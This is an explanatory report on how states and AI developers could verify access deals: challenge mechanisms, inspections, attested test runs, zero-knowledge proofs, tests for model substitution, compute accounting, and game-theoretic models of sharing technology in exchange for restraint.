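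### Why a small doubt can be enough

Even without renegotiation, the mechanism depends on each side being certain of what the other knows. Aghion and colleagues showed that tiny doubts about this can stop the two sides from reporting truthfully. Suppose strong and weak models are equally likely, the state misjudges about one model in 10,000, and the developer misjudges about one in 100. If the state always reported honestly, a developer that thought its model was strong but heard the state report "weak" would be 99% confident that it had misjudged the model itself, so it would not challenge the report. The state could then report "weak" whenever the model was strong and save 4 each time.

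Making errors rarer doesn't help as long as the reporting party's errors remain much rarer than the other party's. Letting the parties randomise their behaviour doesn't bring them close to honesty either. With another pattern of small errors, there is also a stable outcome in which the state always reports "weak" and the developer never challenges because it expects the state to refuse the licence at 6.

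The problem goes beyond this set of rules. The parties want the price to rise with quality, but a state that can get the licence for 10 likes that outcome at least as much when the model is strong. Its preferences therefore don't separate an honest report of "weak" from a dishonest one without the threat of a challenge. Aghion and colleagues proved that any contract in stages with this kind of goal also has a bad outcome under some arbitrarily small doubt. *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016) objects that they allowed for too many kinds of doubt, because people usually know their own preferences better than others do. That restriction is fair, but the problem remains in the licence example, where the state already knows its own valuation best.

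An access trigger can be abused in the same way. The developer knows its models far better than visiting engineers do. If the developer tells them that the impressive system they have seen fails on important tasks, they may well believe it.

### What happened in the laboratory

Aghion, Fehr and colleagues, in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation* (2018), tested the mechanism on 348 students in Melbourne. Half were buyers and half sellers, and they played 20 rounds with changing partners. In each round the buyer was to receive a container worth either 70 or 20. The buyer reported its value and paid half of the reported amount, unless the seller challenged the report. After a challenge, the buyer paid a fine of 25 and was offered the container at a new price, which was 25 if the buyer had reported 20 and 75 if the buyer had reported 70.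 If the buyer accepted, the seller received the fine as well as the price. If the buyer refused, the seller also paid 25 and nobody got the container.

The players learned about the container's value from a coloured ball drawn from it, and in half of the rounds the colour revealed the value with certainty. Even then, buyers who knew the container was worth 70 reported 20 in 30.8% of cases. Sellers challenged 93.4% of these lies and only 4.1% of honest reports of 70. At those rates, a buyer could expect to earn about 33 by telling the truth and 23 by lying and accepting the new offer. In the last four rounds, about a quarter of reports on valuable containers were still false.

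Buyers lied largely because they feared that a truthful report would be challenged, which would cost them at least 25. In a follow-up with 90 participants, buyers put the chance of such a challenge at 30% on average, when it was 9%. They also thought that 59% of lies would be challenged, when 85% were. Given those average beliefs, lying appears to earn about 37 and telling the truth only 17. Most of the honest reports came from buyers who expected to lose money by them, so much of the truthful reporting that the fines were meant to produce came from buyers' own honesty instead. Buyers who always lied never learned how rarely truthful reports were challenged.

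In the other rounds the ball was occasionally the wrong colour. The share of lies rose to 45.9% when the ball was wrong 5% of the time, and to 52.2% when it was wrong 10% of the time. Sellers also challenged about a fifth of the low reports that matched what they had seen. An additional experiment with an error rate of only 1% produced about as many lies as the one with 5%.

The rate of lying fell when sellers could no longer challenge a report of 70. By the second half of those sessions, it was 7.1% without errors and 27.0% with errors of 10%. This suggests that a contract should protect a party that reports against its own interest. For example, a developer that admits reaching the trigger should face no further dispute about it. But this simpler version is not enough when each side has to report something about its own position.

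Fines can also cause resentment. Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021), in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, found that people retaliate against a fine even when the challenge was justified. Aghion, Fehr and colleagues cite estimates from an earlier version of that work, which suggest that participants would give up between $0.17 and $0.46 to destroy $1 of a seller's money after a legitimate challenge. In the licence example, a state caught lying could refuse the offer and lose 1 to make the developer lose 17, or about $0.06 for each $1. A state that behaved like these participants would refuse, and a developer that foresaw this would not challenge. Fehr, Powell and Wilkening designed a new mechanism that accounts for this wish to retaliate, and it achieved high rates of truthful reporting.

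The experimental subjects were students playing for small sums, and ministries with lawyers may behave differently. Maskin suggested to the experimenters that parties who write their own contract could discuss beforehand how each would behave, which might reduce their fear of an unjustified challenge. But higher stakes could make that fear worse, since an honest developer would lose far more from a challenge than an honest student did.

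### Which access deals could use it

The mechanism fits best when the recipient holds the weights. The state and the developer can then test the same model as often as they like, so they could use their reports to set the model's price. The mechanism would not help the state discover a better model that the developer had kept back.

Engineers embedded in the developer may know about such a model if the developer gives them access to it. Microsoft was better placed than most recipients because it had rights to some of OpenAI's confidential research. Supplying Anthropic gives Amazon no such access, so Amazon could not safely challenge a claim that the next Claude was not ready. A customer who uses a model through the developer's servers knows even less. Government testers know only about the models that developers submit to them. Even embedded engineers would probably misjudge whether a model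 was "strong" more than once in 100 cases, and in Melbourne, errors that rare were enough to encourage lying.

Expert determination is simpler. The parties appoint a specialist to decide a technical question and agree to accept the answer. Buyers and sellers of companies often let an accountant settle the final price this way. The panel that was to verify OpenAI's declaration of AGI had the same role. The recipient doesn't need to know the truth, and neither side has to trust the other's reasoning. But the expert must have access to the model, enough skill to judge it and no stake in the result.

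An expert also makes much smaller fines possible. Suppose the developer owes access to a strong model that would cost it 24 to share, and an expert would detect a false denial 90% of the time. A developer caught lying must deliver the model and pay a fine. Lying then costs it 0.9 × (24 + the fine) on average, while honesty costs it 24, so honesty costs less if the fine is above about 2.7. The challenge mechanism needed a fine of more than 24. An honest developer has less to fear from a fine of 3 than from a fine of 30, even if the expert sometimes makes a mistake.

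The recipient's engineers are still useful when there is an expert. They can say which model the expert should examine and which tests that model does well on, even if their own word would not convince a court.

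## Can the recipient check what the developer has without being given it?

An expert has to examine a model to judge it, and the developer may worry that the examination will give away part of what it wants to sell. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Buyers don't know what information, such as a secret formula, is worth until they have seen it, so they won't pay much for it beforehand, and afterward they don't need to pay.

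Arrow's paradox applies in full to know-how. If a developer explained a new training method well enough for a state's engineers to judge it, it would have taught them the method. A model is easier to sell because people can use it without learning how it works. The developer can keep the weights on its own servers, let the state's officials ask the model questions for a week, and then end their access. The officials would have learned much of what they need to know to value a year's access, but they would still have to pay for that year.

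A trial still gives something away. A state that wants a model mainly to find flaws in its power grid's software could find many of them during the trial and keep the list. It could also train its own model to imitate the answers, a technique called distillation. Limiting the number of questions makes both harder. The state can also ask only questions whose answers it already knows, because those answers are useful only as evidence of what the model can do. It should write the questions itself, since the model may have learned published ones in training, but then the state also has a secret to protect.

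### Inspection that reveals too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman studied a similar problem between rival states. An arms agreement needs enough inspection to show that each side is keeping it, but inspectors may also learn things that would help their own country in a war. If one side needs more inspection to be reassured than the other can safely allow, they don't reach an agreement, even though both would have gained from one.

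Inspections can expose secrets that an agreement doesn't cover. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues on how states could check each other's compliance, gives the example of Saddam Hussein, who obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors partly because he feared they would expose the security apparatus that protected him. The trade-off between verification and secrecy is less severe if inspectors see little beyond what the agreement covers, or if foreign intelligence agencies already know the rest. An inspector searching an AI laboratory for a hidden model would probably see much more than the model, including research plans and security arrangements.

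The worked example, in which the state invests 10 for access worth 30, illustrates the trade-off. Suppose an inspection finds a withheld model with probability *t*, and a court then makes the developer deliver it. The state gains 30*t* − 10 on average, so it invests only if *t* is above one third. Suppose the inspection also exposes secrets worth *Lt* to the developer, where *L* is the loss from an inspection certain to find the model. A developer that delivers only when caught then gets 20 − 12*t* − *Lt* on average. When *t* is one third, this is 16 − *L*/3, so a deal is possible only if *L* is below 48.

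With a fine, a lighter inspection is enough. If the developer must also pay slightly more than 108 when caught, a 10% chance of detection will make it deliver voluntarily, because withholding would cost it more than 0.1 × (12 + 108) = 12 on average. The developer then gets 8 − 0.1*L*, and a deal is possible as long as *L* is below 80.

The two sides can also design an inspection that exposes less. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory. The treaty limited how much detail the sensors could record, and the country being observed could inspect the aircraft before the flight or supply its own. Most proposals for checking AI models are likewise meant to answer one question about a model without revealing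 anything else.

### "This model can do X"

A developer can prove that it has a capable model by demonstrating it. Harack and colleagues compare this to a state proving that it has nuclear weapons by detonating one. The usual arrangement is third-party testing, in which an outside laboratory tests the model through the developer's servers and reports the result. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has such agreements with several developers. The recipient then has to trust the laboratory, and the laboratory has to trust that the developer's servers are running the right model. A developer could send the test questions to a much more expensive system than the one it plans to deliver.

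Luck can also mislead the recipient. Suppose a contract requires a score of at least 80 on 100 questions. A model that can answer 75% of such questions would still pass about 15% of the time, and a developer allowed five attempts with fresh questions would pass at least once more than half the time. With 1,000 questions, a pass mark of 800 and a single attempt, the chance of passing falls below 1 in 1,000. A contract should therefore fix the number of attempts as well as the pass mark. Test scores can also understate what a model can do.

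The state has to trust fewer people if the test is an attested run on secure hardware:

1. The developer computes a fingerprint of the weights. This is a short string that would change if anyone altered the weights, but it doesn't reveal them.
2. Both sides read and approve the program that will run the test.
3. The developer loads its encrypted weights, and the state its encrypted questions, into a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a chip whose contents even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter.
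4. The chip runs the test and signs a statement, called an attestation, which contains the score and the fingerprints of the weights and the program.

A state can question a model on a protected chip without seeing the model's weights or revealing its questions to the developer. Some leading AI chips already have the necessary features, which seem to slow a model down only slightly. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested a model with 8 billion parameters (weights) on one Nvidia chip with and without the protection. The protection reduced the chip's output by about 3% when it handled 64 requests at once and by 15% when it handled only one. The smaller figure is more relevant to commercial servers, which usually handle many requests together. But the most capable models run on many chips at once, so this measurement is a weak guide to how much the protection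 would slow them down.

Attestation also requires the state to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the developer, and a determined owner might break into the chip. Scher and Thiergart (2024) doubt that existing chips could withstand a well-resourced state, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. A company selling access to a government has fewer resources for such an attack and could lose customers if anyone discovered it, so existing chips may well be good enough for a commercial deal.

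With a zero-knowledge proof, the state doesn't have to trust a chip. Such a proof shows mathematically that a computation had a certain result, and anyone can check it without seeing the data used in the computation. A developer could prove that weights with a particular fingerprint produced the answers in a test, while keeping the weights secret.

The difficulty is the amount of computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that the zkLLM system took 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, although checking the proof took only 2.4 seconds. At that rate, a test with 1,000 questions would take four and a half days to prove, even if each answer needed only one run. Wang (2026) explains in *NanoZK* why the amount of computation rises so quickly. A proof that treats a whole model as one calculation has to satisfy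 more than a billion conditions even for GPT-2 Small, which has only 124 million parameters. Wang proposes proving each layer separately and linking the proofs, which greatly reduces the memory required.

Other recent results are more encouraging. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) presents proofs about a model's training. For a text of 512 tokens (words or parts of words), the main proving work took 16 seconds on the smallest model and 131 seconds on one with 13 billion parameters, about 100 times larger. Computing the fingerprint took roughly another two minutes per billion parameters. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a method that takes milliseconds, but it depends on the assumption that different models leave distinguishable traces in their internal calculations. It also sends the recipient a small part of the weights with each proof, so it gives up some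 of the secrecy of zero-knowledge proofs. For the largest models, attested runs are currently more practical.

### "The model you are using is the one we promised"

A developer might pass the test in March with the promised model and answer the state's questions in June with a cheaper one. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) showed how a customer can detect such a switch from the text alone. The customer sends the same prompts to the service and to a genuine copy of the model. Even two batches of answers from one model differ somewhat, because the model chooses its words partly at random. The customer therefore tests whether the service's answers differ from the genuine copy's by more than this randomness would explain.

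Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than $1 each, and flagged 11. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, they would have expected to flag only one or two if every service had run the original models. The result is good evidence that many services had changed the models, but not that they were cheating. A company may have compressed a model to save memory or set it up incorrectly.

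A company can make cheating much harder to detect by using a compressed model for only some of its answers. Cai and colleagues found that the same test did no better than chance when only 20% of the answers came from a compressed model. Programs trained to recognise a model's writing style were right about half of the time, no better than guessing. Exam scores were not much help either, since a compressed version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters scored 77.8 on a general knowledge test, against 78.2 for the original. A customer would lose little from that substitution if the model's other work were affected as little. But compression lowered the 8-billion-parameter version's score on a mathematics test by about a quarter.

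Honest companies also run the same model with different settings, which changes the text, so a test that doesn't account for this will wrongly flag some of them. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm, first estimates the setting that best explains a whole batch of answers, then counts the individual answers that are still very unlikely under the claimed model. The tester needs a copy of that model's weights, so the method suits open models.

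*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that also works for closed models, such as Claude and GPT. The tester repeatedly asks a model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models choose some options more often than others, and this pattern distinguishes one model from another. The tester compares the pattern with the one from a trusted service, usually the developer's own.

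| Test | What the tester needs | False alarms | Substitutions detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Answers from the genuine model | 5% | Typically 77%, if every answer comes from an altered model |
| *API-TAIL* | The claimed model's weights | At most 6.9% on 26 honest services | At least 69% in 13 of 16 settings, if 10% of answers come from another model |
| Miao and colleagues | A trusted service that runs the genuine model | Set at about 5% | Nearly all, if every answer comes from another model; over 99.5% of all verdicts correct for four models studied closely |

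These figures are encouraging for tests that cost cents, but the failures matter more for access deals. In one setting, *API-TAIL* never detected a 10% substitution by the previous version of the same model, even with twice as many questions. It detected that previous version 69% of the time when a different company ran the model. A developer is most likely to substitute its own previous version, because that version is already running and its answers look plausible.

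The method of Miao and colleagues has a different weakness. It can check a reseller against the developer, but it cannot check the developer, because nobody outside the developer has a genuine copy of the model to compare with. A ministry that buys Claude through Amazon could compare Amazon's service with Anthropic's own and discover whether Amazon had switched the model. If Anthropic switched it on both services, the answers would still match.

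A partial remedy is to compare the service with its own past, as Gao and colleagues also suggest. The ministry could record a batch of answers on the day of the acceptance test and compare new answers with them every month. This would reveal a later change, but it would also flag improvements. It might flag changes of settings too, since Miao and colleagues found that even minor ones could make some models fail.

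The ministry also has to allow for false alarms. If each monthly test has a 5% false alarm rate, an honest developer has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. If the ministry repeats the test after every alarm and complains only if the service fails twice, the chance falls to 3%. At the typical detection rate of 77%, a real substitution would have a 60% chance of failing both tests in any one month, and a 94% chance of doing so at least once in three months. These figures assume that errors in one test are independent of errors in the next.

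A developer that recognises the test questions can send them to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns against specially constructed questions for this reason. A developer can easily notice someone asking for a random colour 50 times. *API-TAIL* uses ordinary conversations, programming tasks and mathematics problems, which look more like normal use.

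Attestation would be a more direct check. If the chips running the model for the ministry sign a statement containing the fingerprint from the acceptance test, the ministry knows that the model has the same weights, without needing a copy of them. It would still have to check the program around the model, which could add restrictions or shorten answers. A recipient should ask for attestation before it pays, because the developer has to install the right hardware and agree to supply the signed statements, and the recipient can't impose this later.

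### "We have no better model"

All these methods examine a model that the developer has chosen to present, so none of them can show that the developer has no better one. Harack and colleagues describe the general asymmetry: a state can prove that a laboratory exists by opening its doors, but it has no similar way to prove that one doesn't exist. To be convinced that something is absent, an inspector has to rule out every place where it might be.

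In 2026 a customer could have tested Claude Fable 5 for months without finding any sign of Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic kept in limited preview. Customers knew about Mythos 5 because Anthropic had announced it, which a developer that wanted to hide such a model would not do.

Counting a developer's computing power is the most promising way to limit what it could be hiding. Training a leading model takes many chips for a long time, and chips are physical objects that inspectors can count. Scher and Thiergart call the method compute accounting. Inspectors establish how many chips the developer has, and the developer keeps a register of what each chip has been used for. The inspectors check the register and subtract the work they have confirmed from the total the chips could have done. If the remainder is too small to train a better model, the developer probably hasn't trained one.

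Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, which provide 10 million chip-days in 100 days, and training a better model would take 3 million. If inspectors can confirm 80% of the register, the remaining 2 million chip-days are too few to train that model. But the unexplained time keeps adding up, and after 150 days it reaches 3 million. To rule out a hidden model for a whole year, the inspectors would have to confirm about 92%. If a more efficient training method halved the necessary computing power, the 2 million unexplained chip-days from the first 100 days would be enough.

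The inspectors can check the register by re-running a random sample of the developer's jobs. If a tenth of the registered jobs are false, re-running 30 gives a 96% chance of catching at least one. If only 1% are false, the inspectors need to re-run about 300 for the same confidence. But they can't expect the results to match exactly. Cai and colleagues never got identical text from commercial services and their own copy of a model across 100 questions, even with settings that should have removed the randomness. The comparison therefore has to tolerate small differences, and a dishonest developer could try to hide something within that tolerance.

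Re-running a job also requires the developer's code and data, which brings back the problem that Coe and Vaynman described. The proposed solution is a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard together. The developer's machines record fingerprints of their work while they run. The developer later submits the encrypted originals to the neutral data centre, which confirms that they match the fingerprints, re-runs the work and reports only whether it followed the rules.

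Even perfect accounts of the declared chips could miss some training. The developer could use undeclared chips or spread the training over many small data centres. It could also improve a model that the inspectors already know about, since further training can take much less computing power than the original run. A promise not to train a new model of a given size is therefore easier to verify than a promise not to develop a better one. Scher and Thiergart focus on the first and largest stage of training, but acknowledge that agreements may also need to cover later stages and the use of models.

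Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic about agreements not to build superintelligence. They argue that such a project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and would not be part of the ordinary economy, and that inspection has worked best under those conditions in the past. Access deals rarely meet those conditions, because a developer trains its next commercial model, runs experiments and serves customers on the same kinds of chips, often in the same buildings. An inspector therefore can't treat a large data centre as suspicious in itself.

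### How soon the methods could be ready

Harack and colleagues think that deals in which one state shares AI resources with another can be verified today, within political limits. But their main worry about these deals is that the receiving state might misuse what it gets. For the recipient, checking whether the developer has kept back a better model is closer to regulating everything that happens in a data centre. They rate that as unverifiable today but possible to verify after five years of serious effort, and suggest that a few years might be enough.

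| Method | State of readiness |
|---|---|
| Inspectors who count chips in declared data centres and install cameras | Possible at once, if the owner lets them in |
| Trusted execution environments on existing chips | On sale for some leading chips, but perhaps not secure against a state |
| Monitoring devices attached to a data centre's network | Several months to design, build and install at best; the cost at full scale is unknown |
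| A secure processor beside each AI chip, which could also enforce a deal | Probably under two years to design and test one version |
| New monitoring features inside AI chips | Several years until enough of the new chips are in use |
| A neutral data centre for re-running secret work | Still needs research, and has to start early |

These estimates come from the two reports and are rough. Scher and Thiergart say that most of the methods they examined still need years of research, and that closer physical access can often replace technology that isn't ready. A government might accept such access in a treaty to prevent a catastrophe, but a cloud company is unlikely to get permission to put cameras in a developer's other data centres, especially if a competitor owns them. Bucknall and colleagues think research on verification is one of the safer subjects for rival states to work on together,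 as the United States and the Soviet Union did on verifying nuclear tests. Such work could begin before the states have reached any agreement to verify.

In the meantime, a recipient can ask the developer for a list of all its models, including those it uses only internally, with the right to test any of them and a penalty for leaving one out. Inspectors then have a definite statement to check, and a single document or witness could prove an omission. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower protections to be effective, and neither requires new technology. If 50 employees know about an unlisted model and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 64%. With 200 employees, it is 98%. A model that improves the developer's own work is useful only if many employees can use it, so the most valuable models to hide may also be the hardest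 to keep secret.

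## Can rivals trade technology for restraint when they cannot monitor each other?

Rival states may refuse inspections that would reveal hidden AI models. They could still reach a deal if each had its own reasons to comply. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, study a deal in which the leader in an AI race shares some of its discoveries and the laggard gives up its own research. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use civilian nuclear technology and checks that they do not use it to build weapons. The paper is a preliminary draft, but its model is simple, and recalculating it reproduces the main numerical example.

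### The model

Two states each have a stock of AI knowledge, counted in discoveries, and the leader is ahead by at least one. At some higher level of knowledge lies transformative AI, a breakthrough that would change the whole competition, but neither state knows where that threshold is. Each period runs as follows:

1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs it 1.
2. A state that does research makes a discovery with probability ν. It also causes an accident with probability φ, and every accident costs both states λ.
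3. A discovery that goes beyond what anyone knew before turns out to be transformative AI with probability θ.
4. The state that is ahead decides how many of its discoveries to share, if any.

A discovery that only one state has is worth α to it in every later period. If both have it, each gets α/2. Whoever reaches transformative AI gets τ in every later period, the other state loses κ, and neither has any further moves. Shared discoveries cause no accidents because the leader has already tested them.

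Under the deal, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader discovers something, it shares one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader doesn't share the last discovery, which brings transformative AI. If either state breaks the deal, both race from then on. The laggard gains a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research, and the leader can be sure of reaching transformative AI before its rival. Both also suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

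### Why the gap can be too small or too large

The main example uses a discount factor of 0.95, so a permanent gain of 1 per period, starting next period, is worth 19 today. Each state that does research causes an expected accident loss (λφ) of 0.25 for both states. The other values are ν = 0.4, θ = 0.1, α = 0.9, τ = 1 and κ = 4. With these values, the leader needs 25 periods on average to reach transformative AI.

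While the deal lasts, the leader spends 1 on research each period and expects to lose 0.25 to accidents. It has a 36% chance of an ordinary discovery, which is worth 0.45 a period after the leader shares an older one, or 8.55 today. It also has a 4% chance of transformative AI, which is worth 0.9 + 1 a period, or 36.1 today. The leader's expected net gain is therefore 0.36 × 8.55 + 0.04 × 36.1 − 1.25 = 3.27 per period. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a 96% chance that the race continues into the next period, the deal is worth 3.27/(1 − 0.95 × 0.96) = 37.2 to the leader. The same calculation gives −2.4 for the laggard, because the value of the shared discoveries doesn't quite make up for the certainty of losing the race.

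The leader is most tempted to break the deal just after a discovery. If it shares, it can expect 35.3 (0.95 × 37.2). If it withholds, it keeps an extra 8.55 but starts a race, with its lead increased by one.

| Gap | Leader shares | Leader withholds | Laggard refrains | Laggard does research | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.3 | 32.2 | −2.4 | 1.7 | Laggard breaks the deal |
| 2 | 35.3 | 34.5 | −2.4 | −4.7 | Deal holds |
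| 3 | 35.3 | 35.8 | −2.4 | −8.2 | Leader breaks the deal |

The figures exclude what each state earns from knowledge it already has. A laggard only one discovery behind has a good chance of winning, so it races. If the gap is three or more, the leader does not fear a race enough to keep sharing. The laggard holds back and the leader keeps sharing only when the gap is two. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

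The effect depends on how much ordinary discoveries are worth (α). With the other values unchanged, a laggard that is hopelessly far behind gives up on its own if α is below about 0.33. Between 0.33 and 0.5, it would keep doing research, but the leader would share with it however large the gap, mainly to avoid accidents. Above 0.5, the leader refuses to share with a distant laggard. If α is 1.2, the leader shares only at a gap of one, while the laggard accepts only at a gap of two or more, so they make no deal.

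Higher stakes can also make a deal possible. If losing the race lowers a rival's payoff by 1 per period instead of 4, the laggard would accept the deal at any gap, but the leader would never offer it because losing would do it too little harm. If the loss is 8 per period, the leader is willing to share up to a gap of three, but the laggard accepts only at a gap of three or more. The gap at which both agree therefore moves from two to three. Because higher stakes make the leader more willing to share but the laggard less willing to concede, they help only when the leader was the one refusing.

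They don't make the race safer if the deal fails. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely.

### When the two sides can hide what they do

So far we have assumed that each state sees everything the other does. Stafford and Trager also consider a laggard that can do research in secret. It cannot openly use anything it learns beyond what the leader has shared, since that would reveal the research. If its research goes badly, it still receives the leader's discoveries. But an accident would expose the research and end the deal. If the chance of an accident were 10% per period, for example, the laggard would have about a 35% chance of getting through ten periods undetected.

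For some parameter values in the model, the laggard gains by cheating, so the leader never agrees to share. The laggard complies without being monitored when transformative AI is probably many periods away, or when accidents are likely or costly. Stafford and Trager add that a little cheating might help by making laggards more willing to join an agreement, and that large-scale cheating would require hiring and purchases that others would notice.

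In another case, the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, so it can't insist that the leader share one discovery for each new one it makes. The two instead agree that the leader will share one discovery every *K* periods, and the laggard starts racing if the leader ever misses a date. The laggard can then easily observe whether the leader has met its obligation.

Discoveries happen by chance, so the gap between the rivals grows or shrinks with the leader's luck, and even an honest leader may have nothing to share when a transfer is due. A leader that starts one discovery ahead, makes a discovery with probability 0.4 each period and must share one every three periods has about a 5% chance of having nothing left to share on the second date. The laggard can't tell whether the leader is unlucky or dishonest, so it has to end the deal either way. Even so, Stafford and Trager find that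 the deal can work if the probability and value of discoveries are both moderate and each discovery is unlikely to bring transformative AI.

These results show that monitoring is sometimes unnecessary, but not how often, because Stafford and Trager calculated them numerically for particular values and nobody knows the real ones. They also considered one hidden action at a time, so the results don't cover a deal in which neither state can see what the other does. The problem of counting discoveries also remains, since a leader could meet every date on the schedule with trivial ones. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could instead hand over all its research up to a certain date, but the laggard would then have to know whether it had received everything.

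Stafford and Trager argue that a leader has little to gain from hiding discoveries, since it can't sell products based on them. This argument is weaker now that developers use unreleased models for their own research. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examine that case in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which models two firms choosing how fast to develop AI. Both face a risk of disaster whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, which progresses at a constant speed. The firms don't share technology, but they may still restrain themselves. They race if the risk is low and keep pace with safety research if it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible.

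Restraint is harder to sustain when each firm can hide its progress until it deploys a model. If safety research advances at half the firms' top speed and deployment comes six months after development, a firm that secretly races can gain the equivalent of three months' work at full speed before its rival sees anything. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that transparency about internal capabilities matters. Their result differs from Stafford and Trager's partly because a laggard that has already conceded the race loses little if the leader is secretly further ahead, whereas a firm that has slowed down in the hope of staying level loses a lot if its rival is secretly ahead.

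### Why sharing technology can work when cash does not

A leader that wants its rival to stop can offer it money or technology. Money is easier to count than discoveries and doesn't help the rival build anything dangerous, but *The IAEA Solution* argues that sharing technology can work in cases where the leader couldn't credibly promise to keep paying.

Under a cash deal, the leader continues its research and the laggard does none, so the gap grows. If a laggard five discoveries behind would give up the race without being paid, the leader has no reason to pay once the gap reaches five. A laggard that is four behind can see that payments are about to end, so it starts racing while it still has a chance. The leader foresees this and stops paying at a gap of three. The same reasoning applies to smaller gaps, so there is no deal at all. A single large payment at the start doesn't help, because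 the laggard could take the money and race anyway.

If the leader shares technology, the gap between the rivals stays constant. The laggard remains as dangerous a competitor after twenty periods as it was at the start, so the leader has the same reason to keep its promise throughout.

In the worked example with repeated dealing, a developer that withholds access saves 12 and loses 8 in every later period. With a discount factor of 0.9, those later losses are worth 72, so the developer keeps its promise. Now suppose the developer provides access in return for the state's restraint, and the 8 is what it would lose each period if the state restarted its own AI programme. If this threat weakens by a fifth in each period that the state's engineers are idle, the total loss falls to 9.7 after nine periods, which is less than the 12 saved by withholding access. The developer would then stop delivering,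 and a state that foresaw this would not give up its programme in the first place.

Access to a model through the developer's servers, like cash, does not preserve a state's ability to build its own. Stafford and Trager mention such access in a footnote to their discussion of payments, as a way to let the laggard use a technology without learning how it works. A state that gives up research in return for access may have excellent AI services for years but lose the ability to build anything comparable. The developer can then raise the price or end the access, and the state has nothing to threaten it with. A state that wants its threat to last should therefore ask for something that keeps its engineers competent, such as training methods or older weights, even if the newest model would be worth more to it immediately.

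Cash can still work under some conditions, however. Stafford and Trager find that payments unravel when discoveries come quickly and transformative AI is far away, because the laggard can then predict fairly well when the money will stop. If discoveries are rare, payments may last long enough to be worth accepting. For some parameter values in the model, only cash works. In the main example, ordinary discoveries are so valuable that the laggard would continue its research however far it fell behind, so its threat to do so never disappears. A payment of 3.2 per period would keep it out of the race at any gap of two or more, including gaps at which the leader refuses to share technology. The leader is more reliable when paying than when sharing because it saves only 3.2 by missing a payment but gains 8.55 by withholding a discovery.

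### Three assumptions that matter

The model has only two players, but a third country could overtake both while the laggard kept its promise, or obtain the shared technology from the laggard. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. A deal between the two leading states could give them time, but they would soon have to bring in others. A leader that has to satisfy several laggards at once might find one too close and another too far behind for a deal to work.

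In the model, a shared discovery also moves the laggard one step up without raising its chance of making the next one. AI may not work like this, because older AI systems can help engineers build newer ones. If the shared technology raised the laggard's chance of a discovery from 0.4 to 0.5, and the laggard kept that advantage after breaking the deal, it would accept the terms of the main example only if it was at least ten discoveries behind.

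*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes a scenario in which a follower is six months behind the leader and gets 81% of its initial progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader. If the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, or 4.4 months if it had as much computing power as the leader. The 81% follows from assumptions about the lag and the time to catch up, and nobody has measured it. But if the true share is anywhere near that, followers already get a great deal from the leader without restraining themselves, and they might offer little restraint in exchange for more.

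*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning, Clare and colleagues) warns that sharing particular AI technologies could narrow the gap between leader and laggard and draw the laggard into a race it would otherwise have avoided. It cites *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), which models when states deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. In that model, if the two states are only moderately hostile or the laggard is weak, the laggard avoids risky technology while it remains behind, so helping it catch up could increase the danger. The deal in *The IAEA Solution* tries to avoid this by keeping the gap constant, which requires the leader to control how much its rival learns.

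Finally, the game ends when somebody reaches transformative AI. This simplifies the mathematics, but it excludes how the winner will treat the laggard, which is probably what the laggard fears most. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) considers a hypothetical agreement under which China would let Western states develop radically transformative AI even if China developed it first. It concludes that very robust technical and institutional measures would be necessary to stop China from breaking the agreement once it had won.

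A credible promise about what happens after the race would make the trade easier. In the main example, a laggard only one discovery behind refuses because losing the race would mean a loss of 4 per period. If the leader could guarantee a loss of only 1, the laggard would accept. Sharing technology can sustain a deal during the race, but the leader would have to keep this guarantee afterwards, when the laggard could no longer enforce it by threatening to resume racing.

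### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Stafford and Trager use the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons as their historical case. Under the treaty, most countries have given up the right to nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s, US President John F. Kennedy warned that many more countries might have them within a decade. Nine countries have them now, although about 40 could build them.

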